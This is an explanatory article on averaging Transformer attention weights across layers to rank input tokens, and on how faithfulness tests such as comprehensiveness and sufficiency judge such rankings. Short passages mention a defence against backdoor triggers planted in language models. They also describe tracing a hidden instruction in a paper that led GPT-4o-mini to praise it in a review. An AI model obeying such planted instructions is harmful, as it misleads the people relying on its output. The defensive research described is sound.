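# Averaging attention across Transformer layers to rank input tokens: methods, comparisons and limits

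## What are attention weights, and what is token attribution?

Layer-averaged attention is a method for explaining the output of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In every layer, a Transformer computes a new set of attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each piece of a text contributes to the processing of another piece. The method averages these weights over the layers and ranks the pieces of the input by the result, assuming that the highest-ranked pieces mattered most for the output. People use these rankings to find out which words led a classifier to its decision, or which passage of a document an answer came from.

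Tokens are the pieces of text a model works with, and may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT, a much-studied Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in the paper *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and adds information about the token's position in the text. A stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger, then updates these vectors, keeping one per position. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block.

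### One attention step

The design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). An attention block contains several heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel. One head updating the vector at one position, the query position $i$, is the simplest case to follow.

The head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by a learned matrix, which gives a query $q_i$. It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ by two further learned matrices, which gives a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Then it takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the matching entries, add up the products) and passes these scores through a function called softmax:

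$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that query position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The sum in the denominator runs over every position $m$ that query position $i$ may attend to. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights for each query position add up to 1.

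Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps with training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries give more extreme scores. Without the division, softmax would then put almost all the weight on one position, and the gradients the model learns from would become very small. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_k = 64$, so their model divides each score by 8.

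With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output $o_i$ is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. The weights are relative, so if the first token's score rose from 2 to 3, the other two tokens would lose weight even though their scores had not changed.

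Each head has its own matrices and so its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads, reasoning that separate heads let a model draw on different kinds of information at different positions, which averaging within a single head would hinder. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. For a film review of 100 tokens, each head produces 100 rows of 100 weights, which makes 1.44 million weights across the model. Even a single query position has 144 rows, one from each head. Getting one score per token requires combining these rows, and the obvious first thing to try is an average, which can be taken in several ways.

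### The rest of the layer

Attention is only part of what happens to a vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole layer as two additions. Leaving out a normalization step that rescales the vectors, layer $l$ computes

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h o_i^{h} W_O^{h}$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

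where $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector that arrives at position $i$ from the layer below, $o_i^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W_O^h$ is a learned matrix that brings this output back to the full width of the vector. The terms $x_i^{l-1}$ and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ on the right-hand sides are the residual connections. They carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output, so that each position keeps what it already held and the block only contributes a change.

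FFN stands for the feed-forward block. In the original design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that reduces it back to 512. Most recent models use a variant with a gate, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes. Both versions process each position separately.

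Attention is therefore the only route by which information gets from one position to another, which is a good reason to look at attention weights when asking where an output came from. The same equations also give reasons for caution. The residual connection carries a position's own content upwards whatever the attention weights are, and the feed-forward block transforms that content in ways the same layer's weights do not record. In higher layers, the vectors that receive attention may also already contain information from other inputs, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. For example, a large weight on position 5 in layer 8 applies to whatever the first seven layers have gathered there, which need not be mainly information from the fifth token.

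### Encoders and causal decoders

The query position to read depends on the kind of model. The original Transformer, built for translation, had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most later models kept only one of the two.

BERT is an encoder in which every position can attend to every other, to the left and right. Devlin and colleagues placed a special classification token at the front of every input. For tasks such as sentiment analysis, they trained a small output layer that reads only the final vector at that position. This arrangement is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision-making models, also describes computing class probabilities from the classification token's final vector. The words of a review can affect the predicted sentiment only through what reaches the classification token, so that token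 is the natural query position.

GPT and the chat models that followed it are causal decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly 0. The first position therefore gives itself a weight of 1 in every head. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix that yields one score per vocabulary entry, then applies another softmax to turn these scores into probabilities. The last position is so the natural query position, and an answer of fifty tokens has fifty such positions, one for each prediction.

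### Token attribution

Token attribution means giving each input token a score for its influence on a particular output. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) formally define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, a list of parts of that input and the output the model generated, and returns one number for each part. The parts can be single tokens, sentences or paragraphs. They call a part influential if removing it would substantially change the model's output, and they measure this change by the drop in the probability of the original output.

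A sentence in a document can support a model's answer without influencing it. For example, the sentence may confirm the answer word for word, but the model may have learned the answer in training and would have given it even if the sentence were deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence, and only influence is relevant when attention weights are used to score tokens.

Methods of token attribution fall into three broad families:

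- Attention-based methods score a token by the attention weights it receives, either raw or combined across heads and layers.
- Gradient-based methods calculate how sensitively the output responds to small changes in the token's input vector.
- Perturbation-based methods delete, mask or replace the token, run the model again and measure how much the output changes.

The boundaries between categories of attribution methods are partly subjective. Some methods fit a simple surrogate model to the results of many ablations, and others use Shapley values from game theory to divide credit among tokens. Ferrando and colleagues count both as perturbation-based, while Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats them as separate families.

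Even an ideal token ranking would give only a partial account of what a model did, because a single score per token can't show connections between tokens. Sun's running example is a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence, both mentioning the Rodney King riots. A token ranking might put "Rodney", "California" and "USA" at the top. But "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and separate scores don't show that connection.

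### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. A token ranking is faithful to the extent that its order matches the tokens' actual effect on the output, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people think should matter.

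Highlighting words can help people use a model even if the highlights have nothing to do with how the model makes decisions. For example, a hypothetical system could colour the words of a text by supposed importance, but actually highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. A test that measured only whether the highlights helped people would give this system a good score.

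Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew which tokens the model relied on would not need the explanation. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems the right standard for attention too, and it means that a few failures are not enough to reject it.

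### Why people turned to attention weights

Researchers were reading attention as explanation before the Transformer existed. Bastings and Filippova trace the practice to an early neural translation system. Its developers plotted which source words the model attended to as it produced each translated word, and often found that the paired words were translations of each other. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention might have the "side benefit" of making models more interpretable, and noted that many of their heads behaved in ways related to sentence structure. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), a study of BERT's attention heads, described the weights as governing how "important" every other token is in producing a token's next vector.

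Attention weights are attractive for token attribution because they are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility that can be shown by colouring the text. They also take little extra compute, since the model already calculates them to produce its output. A gradient needs an additional backward pass, and perturbation needs at least one additional run per ablation. In experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, an ablation-based method needed 32 or more runs per example to match their attention-based one. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention do not store the full table of weights, so one has to recompute them, but in the same experiments a method that did this took less than half the time of a single forward pass.

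Bastings and Filippova argue that the saving from skipping the backward pass should count for very little, because computing a gradient takes one line of code in common software, and a forward and a backward pass together are still fast. Their argument is fair where gradients are available and work better than attention, but whether they work better is an empirical question.

The more serious doubt is whether a token's attention weight shows how important the token was to the model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a scathing film review that a model scored at 0.01, very close to the negative end of the scale. The word "waste" had a high attention weight, but the score stayed at 0.01 when Jain and Wallace substituted a very different set of weights that emphasized words such as "was". The high weight on "waste" therefore does not by itself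 show that the word produced the score. Their model was a recurrent network with a single attention mechanism, so the result does not carry over directly to a Transformer, where each layer's weights affect the vectors from which the next layer computes its own weights.

An attention weight describes one head's update of one vector in one layer. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding the texts in a prompt that led to an output, similarly describes the weight as indicating how much one token would influence the representation of another. Token attribution concerns the output, which depends on all the layers, so a single weight doesn't establish a token's effect on it. Averaging is the simplest way to combine the weights, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe averaging across layers and heads as the typical approach for Transformers. They also cite earlier work in which it gave accurate attributions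 for some models and very inaccurate ones for others. The question is therefore for which models and tasks averaging attention weights over the layers gives a ranking that matches the tokens' actual effect on the output.

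## How is attention averaged across layers?

Write $a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ for the attention weight that query position $i$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads in each layer and a set $Q$ of query positions, the layer-averaged attention score of token $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{L \cdot H \cdot |Q|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in Q} a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

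where $|Q|$ is the number of query positions. For a classifier, $Q$ contains only the classification token. For a generated answer, it usually contains one position per output token, which is how *AttnTrace* defines the average. Every row of attention weights sums to 1, so the scores of all positions together also sum to 1, and $s_j$ is the average share of attention that token $j$ received.

In practice, the procedure has five steps:

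1. Run the model on the input. If the output is a generated answer, append it to the prompt, so that a single forward pass produces the weights for the whole answer.
2. In every head of every layer, take the row of weights for each query position.
3. Add up these rows and divide by how many there are.
4. Remove tokens that should not be ranked, such as a start token, and combine word pieces into words or sentences if needed.
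5. Sort by score.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the procedure leaves a lot open, and the open choices can change which token comes first.

### A worked example

Suppose a causal decoder with three layers and one head per layer has received a start token followed by "key to cabinets" and is about to predict the next word. The query position is the last token, "cabinets", so the weight on "cabinets" is the weight that position gives to itself. The first three rows of the table contain invented weights, and the other rows combine them in different ways.

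| | Start token | key | to | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Layer 2 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Layer 3 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Plain average | 0.633 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.147 |
| Start token dropped, each layer renormalized, then averaged | – | 0.456 | 0.200 | 0.344 |
| Average of layers 2 and 3 only | 0.750 | 0.145 | 0.035 | 0.070 |

The plain average ranks "cabinets" first among the words. Dropping the start token and rescaling the remaining weights in each layer to sum to 1 ranks "key" first instead, and so does leaving out layer 1.

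The reversal happens because the start token receives 40% of the attention in layer 1 but 80% in layer 3. The words share the remaining 60% in layer 1, 30% in layer 2 and 20% in layer 3. Layer 1 therefore has three times as much influence as layer 3 on the order of the words in the plain average, even though the formula weights all layers equally. Renormalizing each layer before averaging removes this imbalance. Dropping the start token after averaging only divides the three word scores by the same number, so their order stays the same and "cabinets" still leads by 0.400 to 0.355.

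English speakers would probably choose "key" because it makes the following verb singular, but that choice reflects what seems plausible to them, and the weights can't show which word the model relied on. Two researchers could average the same weights in different ways, both call the result layer-averaged attention, and publish opposite rankings. Papers often do not report the choices that would explain the difference.

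### Choosing the query position

When the output is a single prediction, researchers usually use the attention row for the position that produces it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf use the classification token's row for both text and image models in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. In their decoder experiments, Jantsch and colleagues take the averaged attention from the last prompt position.

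Methods differ in which attention rows they use for the answer tokens. A decoder predicts each token from the position before it, so *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the row of the preceding position, starting with the last token of the prompt. The formula in *AttnTrace* instead uses the rows of the answer tokens themselves. The choice hardly matters for an answer of fifty tokens, because the two conventions share 49 of their 50 rows. With a one-token answer they share none, and the answer token's row describes a computation that took place after the model had produced the answer.

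Later answer tokens also attend to earlier answer tokens, which leaves less attention for the input tokens. Attention rows from late in an answer may therefore count for less in the ranking than rows from its beginning. Lan and colleagues spread the missing attention evenly over the input tokens. In a plain average, this would add the same amount to every input token and leave the order unchanged, but it can change the order in their method, which does not average over heads.

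Another option is to use every position as a query position. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a defence against hidden triggers planted in language models, averages the attention weights over all layers and heads and scores each token by the attention it receives from the whole text. This measures a token's overall prominence rather than the attention it gets from the position that produces the output. In a causal decoder it would also favour early tokens, because more positions can attend to them.

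### Combining heads and layers

A mean over heads favours tokens that get moderate attention from many heads, while a maximum favours tokens that get strong attention from at least one. Suppose one of eight heads gives token A a weight of 0.80 and the others give it 0.02 each, while all eight give token B a weight of 0.15. Token B ranks higher by the mean (0.150 to 0.118), but token A ranks higher by the maximum (0.80 to 0.15).

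Lan and colleagues take the maximum because they reason that a few specialized heads may carry the important signal, which a mean would mix with noise. Defaults also differ between software toolkits. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.AttentionExplainer*, which explains neural networks that work on graphs, takes the maximum over layers and heads by default. OpenXAI's *AttentionRollout*, which traces attention through the layers, takes the minimum over heads, so a token scores highly only if every head attends to it.

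Some researchers use only the last layer because it is closest to the output. Jantsch and colleagues compared this with averaging over layers. They measured how well the model kept its answer when only the top-ranked tokens remained, and how badly it did when those tokens were removed. Higher scores are better. For the model Qwen3-4B, the better choice depended on the task. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, the average over layers scored 79.86 and the last layer 46.37. On Known 1000, a set of short factual statements, the last layer did slightly better, with 14.79 against 12.85.

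Lan and colleagues multiply attention weights across layers instead of adding them, to find tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. In the example above, multiplying the three weights gives "key" 0.0021 and "cabinets" 0.0012, so "key" ranks higher. But a single weight near zero would bring a token's score close to zero, so Lan and colleagues first multiply each weight by 0.8 and add 0.2. This adjustment reverses the ranking, putting "cabinets" narrowly ahead again, by 0.0286 to 0.0280.

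### Special tokens, words and sentences

The start token in the example is an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention often concentrates on the start token, and measures this by the average weight the token receives from all positions in a head. Reporting the start token's weight in each layer, measured from the chosen query position, would show how much attention was left for the words.

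Chefer and colleagues remove the classification token and the separators before they display a result. Studies that rank only the passages of a document get a similar effect automatically, because the start token does not belong to any passage. However, the formulas in *AttnTrace* and in the work of Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not renormalize the layers. The start token gets no score, but it still determines how much each layer contributes to the ranking, as in the plain average of the example. It is also unclear which tokens to remove, because full stops can attract a lot of attention too but are not special tokens.

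A word's rank can also depend on how the scores of its tokens are combined. If a tokenizer splits "cabinets" into "cabinet" and "s", with average scores of 0.100 and 0.047, adding the scores gives 0.147 and ranks "cabinets" first. Averaging them gives about 0.07, which ranks it below even "to".

The same choice arises for sentences, and published methods differ:

- Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the weights of all tokens in a sentence or passage.
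- The simple baseline in *AttnTrace* averages over all tokens in a passage, while its main method averages over only the five highest-scoring ones.
- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) takes a table of scores for pairs of tokens and averages over all pairs that link one sentence to another.

Adding token scores favours long sentences. A sentence of 40 tokens with an average score of 0.002 gets a total of 0.080, while a sentence of 10 tokens with an average of 0.004 gets 0.040. Averaging would rank the shorter sentence first. Adding seems more natural for predicting the effect of removing a whole sentence, since all its tokens disappear together. The choice matters less when passages have similar lengths, as in the *AttnTrace* tests that split documents into 100-word segments.

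### What the average assumes

Even with all these choices settled, the average is only a good measure of influence under three assumptions.

**Averaging gives every layer and head equal weight.** Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. They asked the model Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three field-goal distances in the report, which were the relevant numbers, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to seemingly unrelated text. The average across all heads ranked a seemingly arbitrary token highest. This is a single example chosen to illustrate their point, but it shows why the researchers went on to learn a separate weight for each head.

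**Averaging assumes that a vector deep in the network still represents the token at its position.** Chefer and colleagues object that averaging blurs the signal and ignores the different roles of the layers. In the example, the vector at "cabinets" may already contain information about "key" by layer 3. If so, part of the 0.04 that "cabinets" receives there should be credited to "key". Ranking sentences instead of tokens should reduce this problem when the mixing happens within a sentence. *AttnTrace* suggests that models may use full stops to collect information about the preceding sentence. In that case, a high weight on a full stop is misleading as a score for that token but useful as part of the sentence's score.

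Averaging attention treats a token's weight as its effect on the output, although the average ignores what the value vectors contain and what later computations do with them. The scores are also never negative. In a review that calls a film superb but too short, "superb" and "short" may push a sentiment classifier in opposite directions, yet both get positive scores. The ranking also doesn't depend on the class one wants to explain, because the classification token has the same attention weights whether the question is why the model leaned towards "positive" or which words supported "negative".

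### Who uses the average

According to Chefer and colleagues, Transformer visualizations commonly treat attention as a relevance score. These visualizations usually use a single layer, and averaging is one way to include the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite two machine translation studies that used averaged attention to explain model behaviour.

The main application in chat models is finding the sources of an answer, in a document or in the steps of the model's written reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used token attribution to remove unimportant passages from a prompt before asking the model again, and included averaged attention among the methods they compared. *Representation Shift* (2025) describes related methods for image models, which discard the parts of an image that receive little attention from the classification token.

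Security researchers use attention to find the text that manipulated a model. In *AttnTrace*'s experiments on six datasets, plain averaging took 0.7 to 3.3 seconds per output, while TracLLM, which repeatedly changes the input and reruns the model, took 96 to 645 seconds. Averaging found fewer of the malicious texts than TracLLM on five of the six datasets, but people try it first because it is much faster.

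Outsiders cannot access the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so *AttnTrace* runs an open model on the same prompt and answer. In one demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. The refined version of the method, using Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the segment with the hidden instruction first. This ranking describes how Llama processed the text, and is informative about GPT-4o-mini only if both models responded to the same passage. That assumption is reasonable for a blunt instruction to ignore everything else, but weaker for ordinary documents.

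Averaged attention is also a standard baseline in papers that propose new attribution methods, including those by Jantsch and colleagues and Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Toolkits such as Inseq, which attributes the outputs of text-generating models, make it easy to compute. Inseq returns a separate weight for every layer and head for the user to combine. Its source file *attention attribution* also defines an "aggregated attention" method that averages over all layers.

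### Getting the weights out of fast code

By default, the widely used Transformers library runs fast attention code that does not keep the weights the formula needs. According to Hugging Face's guide *Attention backends*, users can switch, without reloading the model, to a basic implementation that builds the full matrix of weights in memory. Building the full matrix is fine for short texts.

For long texts, the full matrix becomes too large. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 100 billion weights, or roughly 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. But computing the average requires only the rows of the query positions. Each query position has about 10 million weights, or 20 megabytes. A program can recompute only these weights from the stored vectors, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do.

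*OrigaMI* (2026), a system for running interpretability tools alongside a language model, replaces the fast attention code with a version that also exports every weight above a chosen threshold. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 weights per row, however long the prompt is. Averaging the exported weights treats all smaller ones as zero, which lowers the scores of tokens that receive a little attention in many heads and layers.

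## How is the faithfulness of a token ranking tested?

Researchers test a token ranking by ablation. They remove the top-ranked tokens, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. They can't check the ranking directly because nobody has a list of the tokens the model relied on.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets, proposed two measures that are now widely used. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original output when it receives the full input $x$, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. Then

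$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the top tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.3 without the top two tokens and to 0.8 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which are both good results.

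A ranking can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", a ranking with only "superb" at the top may have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the model can still make the same prediction from "wonderful" after "superb" is removed. The reverse can happen with "not good" if only "not" is ranked at the top, because removing "not" may reverse the prediction, but "not" alone gives the model very little information.

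Later papers use the same names for slightly different quantities. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the change by the original probability and takes the absolute value. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 after an ablation therefore gets the same score as a fall from 0.6 to 0.3, although the rise suggests that the removed tokens were making the output less likely. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) subtracts the sufficiency loss from 1, so that higher is better, and rescales both measures by how much probability the model loses on a blank input.

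For generated answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-$k$ log-probability drop:

$$\log p(x) - \log p(x \setminus T_k)$$

Logarithms are useful here because the probability of a long answer is a product of many token probabilities. A 50-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.005, so its comprehensiveness cannot exceed that value, however important the removed tokens are.

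The same three probabilities from the film review give quite different numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0.9 − 0.3 | 0.60 | Higher |
| Sufficiency (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.10 | Lower |
| Relative comprehensiveness (Hong and colleagues) | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.67 | Higher |
| Relative sufficiency (Hong and colleagues) | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.11 | Lower |
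| Sufficiency before rescaling (Zhao and Aletras) | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 | Higher |
| Top-2 log-probability drop (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 | 1.10 | Higher |

All of these tests measure the probability of one particular output. Some studies measure accuracy instead, which is a worse choice. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that accuracy can mislead even for a linear model. The feature that contributes most to the predicted class may contribute just as much to a rival class, so removing it may not change the prediction.

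### From a single cut-off to a curve

Both measures depend on $k$. DeYoung and colleagues first set it to the average number of tokens that human annotators had marked in each dataset. For rankings, they also average over several cut-offs, namely the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \left[ p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k) \right]$$

Here $B$ is the set of five cut-offs and $T_k$ now contains all tokens up to the $k$-th one. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Percentages make long and short texts comparable, but inputs in one of the datasets average 16 tokens, and 5% of 16 is less than one token.

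One can also plot the probability itself against the share of tokens removed and measure the area under the curve. This method comes from image models, where it is called pixel-flipping. A smaller area means a better explanation, because the probability fell sharply early on (*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, 2025). Jantsch and colleagues call this area disruption. They also measure recovery, the area under the curve when only the top tokens are kept, which should be large. Their total score is recovery minus disruption.

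These areas mean little without a random ranking for comparison. On Qwen3-4B, random rankings scored 1.11 on SQuAD 2.0 and 8.12 on Known 1000. Layer-averaged attention was far better than chance on SQuAD 2.0 (79.86) but less than five points better on Known 1000 (12.85).

Symmetric relevance gain, which Lan and colleagues use, compares two orders of removal. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of image models, writes the same idea as

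$$\Delta A = A^{\text{LeRF}} - A^{\text{MoRF}}$$

where $A^{\text{LeRF}}$ is the area under the curve when the least relevant parts go first, and $A^{\text{MoRF}}$ is the area when the most relevant parts go first. Keeping the top 30% of tokens is the same as removing the bottom 70%, so over the full range from 0 to 100% this is the total score of Jantsch and colleagues under another name. A random ranking should score about zero. Lan and colleagues track either the similarity between the new and the original answer or the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds a text. Perplexity rises when important tokens disappear, so with that version more negative scores are better.

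### Testing the scores below the top

The measures so far mostly reward a method for finding the few most important tokens. The linear datamodeling score also tests whether the other scores are right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sources (tokens or sentences), dropping each source with a probability of one half. For each ablation $j$, they record the actual probability $p^{(j)}$ of the original output and add up the attribution scores $s_i$ of the sources that remain:

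$$\hat{p}^{(j)} = \sum_{i \text{ kept in } j} s_i$$

The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if both put the ablations in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose sources A, B and C have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows four ablations with invented probabilities.

| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
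|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The predicted and actual orders differ only in the middle two rows, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Because the test adds up scores, two methods that rank the tokens identically can get different results if their scores differ in size. The test also puts layer-averaged attention at a disadvantage when some tokens lower the output's probability. Attention weights are never negative, so their sum can never predict that keeping another token will make the output less likely.

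An older test removes one token at a time, ranks the tokens by the resulting change, and correlates this ranking with the one under test. Jain and Wallace used it in their critique of attention, with Kendall's $\tau$ as the correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Removing one token at a time requires a separate model run for each token, which takes a lot of compute for long texts. It also misses redundancy. If two sentences both state the answer, removing either one may change nothing, so both appear unimportant even though the model would fail if both were removed. Random ablations detect this because they sometimes remove both.

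### Comparing a ranking with annotated answers

Many papers also check whether a ranking puts the passage containing the answer at the top. Lan and colleagues did this with 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, where annotators had marked the answer in each text. Such a test measures localization, or how well a method finds the marked passage. If people marked what they consider good evidence, the test measures plausibility, or how well the ranking matches their judgment. Neither kind of test shows what the model used, since a passage can support an answer without influencing the model's output.

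The two kinds of test give different results. In experiments by Lan and colleagues, AtMan, which suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect, scored 0.315 at locating answers, while attention rollout scored 0.147. But on symmetric relevance gain, AtMan did no better than rollout (0.055 against 0.082, with overlapping margins of error). The localization test raised every method's score by using whichever step of the generated answer gave the best match.

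DeYoung and colleagues found a similar split in models with a single attention layer on top. Attention weights matched human annotations better than simple gradients on six of the seven datasets, but had lower comprehensiveness on all seven. In one extreme case, a set of articles about medical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the annotators and gradients scored 0.016, yet removing the tokens that attention ranked highest left the model's confidence practically unchanged. DeYoung and colleagues took their results as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful. Their sufficiency scores fit this reading less well, since attention was slightly better than gradients on five of the seven datasets.

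Localization is the right measure if the aim is to find the answer in a document, but a high localization score is not evidence that the ranking is faithful.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

Ablation produces out-of-distribution inputs, meaning texts unlike those the model saw in training. Removing the five most important words from a review may leave it ungrammatical, and those five words alone are no longer a review. Bastings and Filippova therefore objected that the probability may fall because the input is strange, not because important information was lost.

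This problem probably affects sufficiency more than comprehensiveness, because sufficiency usually removes most of the text. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, DeYoung and colleagues found that removing random tokens lowered the model's probability by 0.08 on average, while keeping only random tokens lowered it by 0.49.

The way of removing a token matters too, and the main studies all do it differently:

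- Hong and colleagues delete tokens and join up the rest into a new prompt. This changes the positions of the remaining tokens and puts unrelated words next to each other.
- Jantsch and colleagues replace the token's input vector with zeros. The position stays in place and can still receive attention. In a Llama model, a zero vector has a zero key in the first layer and so an attention score of 0, which softmax turns into $\exp(0) = 1$ before dividing, not into nothing.
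- Cohen-Wang and colleagues block all attention to the token in every layer and head. Nothing can then flow from it to other positions, but the text has a gap that ordinary text does not have.

These choices may help explain conflicting results. Hong and colleagues tested their method, DePass, on Known 1000 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and found that deleting its top tokens did more damage than deleting those of layer-averaged attention. Jantsch and colleagues zeroed the tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version, and layer-averaged attention scored better than DePass, with a disruption of 5.97 against 7.55 (lower is better). Because the models also differed, the reversal can't be attributed to the removal method alone. A fair comparison would test all three removal methods on one model. *MambaLIFT* makes a similar check for images, repeating its test with blurred patches instead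 of patches of average colour.

Several methods reduce the problem that ablated text is unfamiliar to the model. A random ranking shows how much damage ablation does regardless of which tokens are removed, although it can't rule out that some rankings break sentences more badly than others. Removing whole sentences leaves more natural text than removing scattered words. Jantsch and colleagues kept the question and instructions intact and zeroed tokens only within the passage or review. Another approach, which DeYoung and colleagues contrast with their own, retrains the model on ablated texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but this produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

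### Do ablation tests favour ablation methods?

A method that scores tokens by removing them has an advantage in a test that also removes tokens. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) argues that faithfulness measures can themselves count as attribution methods. This is true of the single-token test, where a method that removes one token at a time would get a perfect score by definition.

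Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tried to test faithfulness without ablation. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar explanations for inputs with the same meaning. They gave multilingual models a pair of sentences in English and the same pair in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French, computed token scores for both versions, then matched the translated words and correlated their scores. Translations are natural text, so this test avoids the out-of-distribution problem.

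In the translation test, methods based on perturbation or on a surrogate model had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.23, while the best gradient-based method reached 0.72. Under comprehensiveness, the same methods all scored between 0.28 and 0.32. The standard deviation across methods was 0.25 in the translation test, but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that ablation tests unjustifiably favour perturbation-based methods and are too noisy to tell methods apart.

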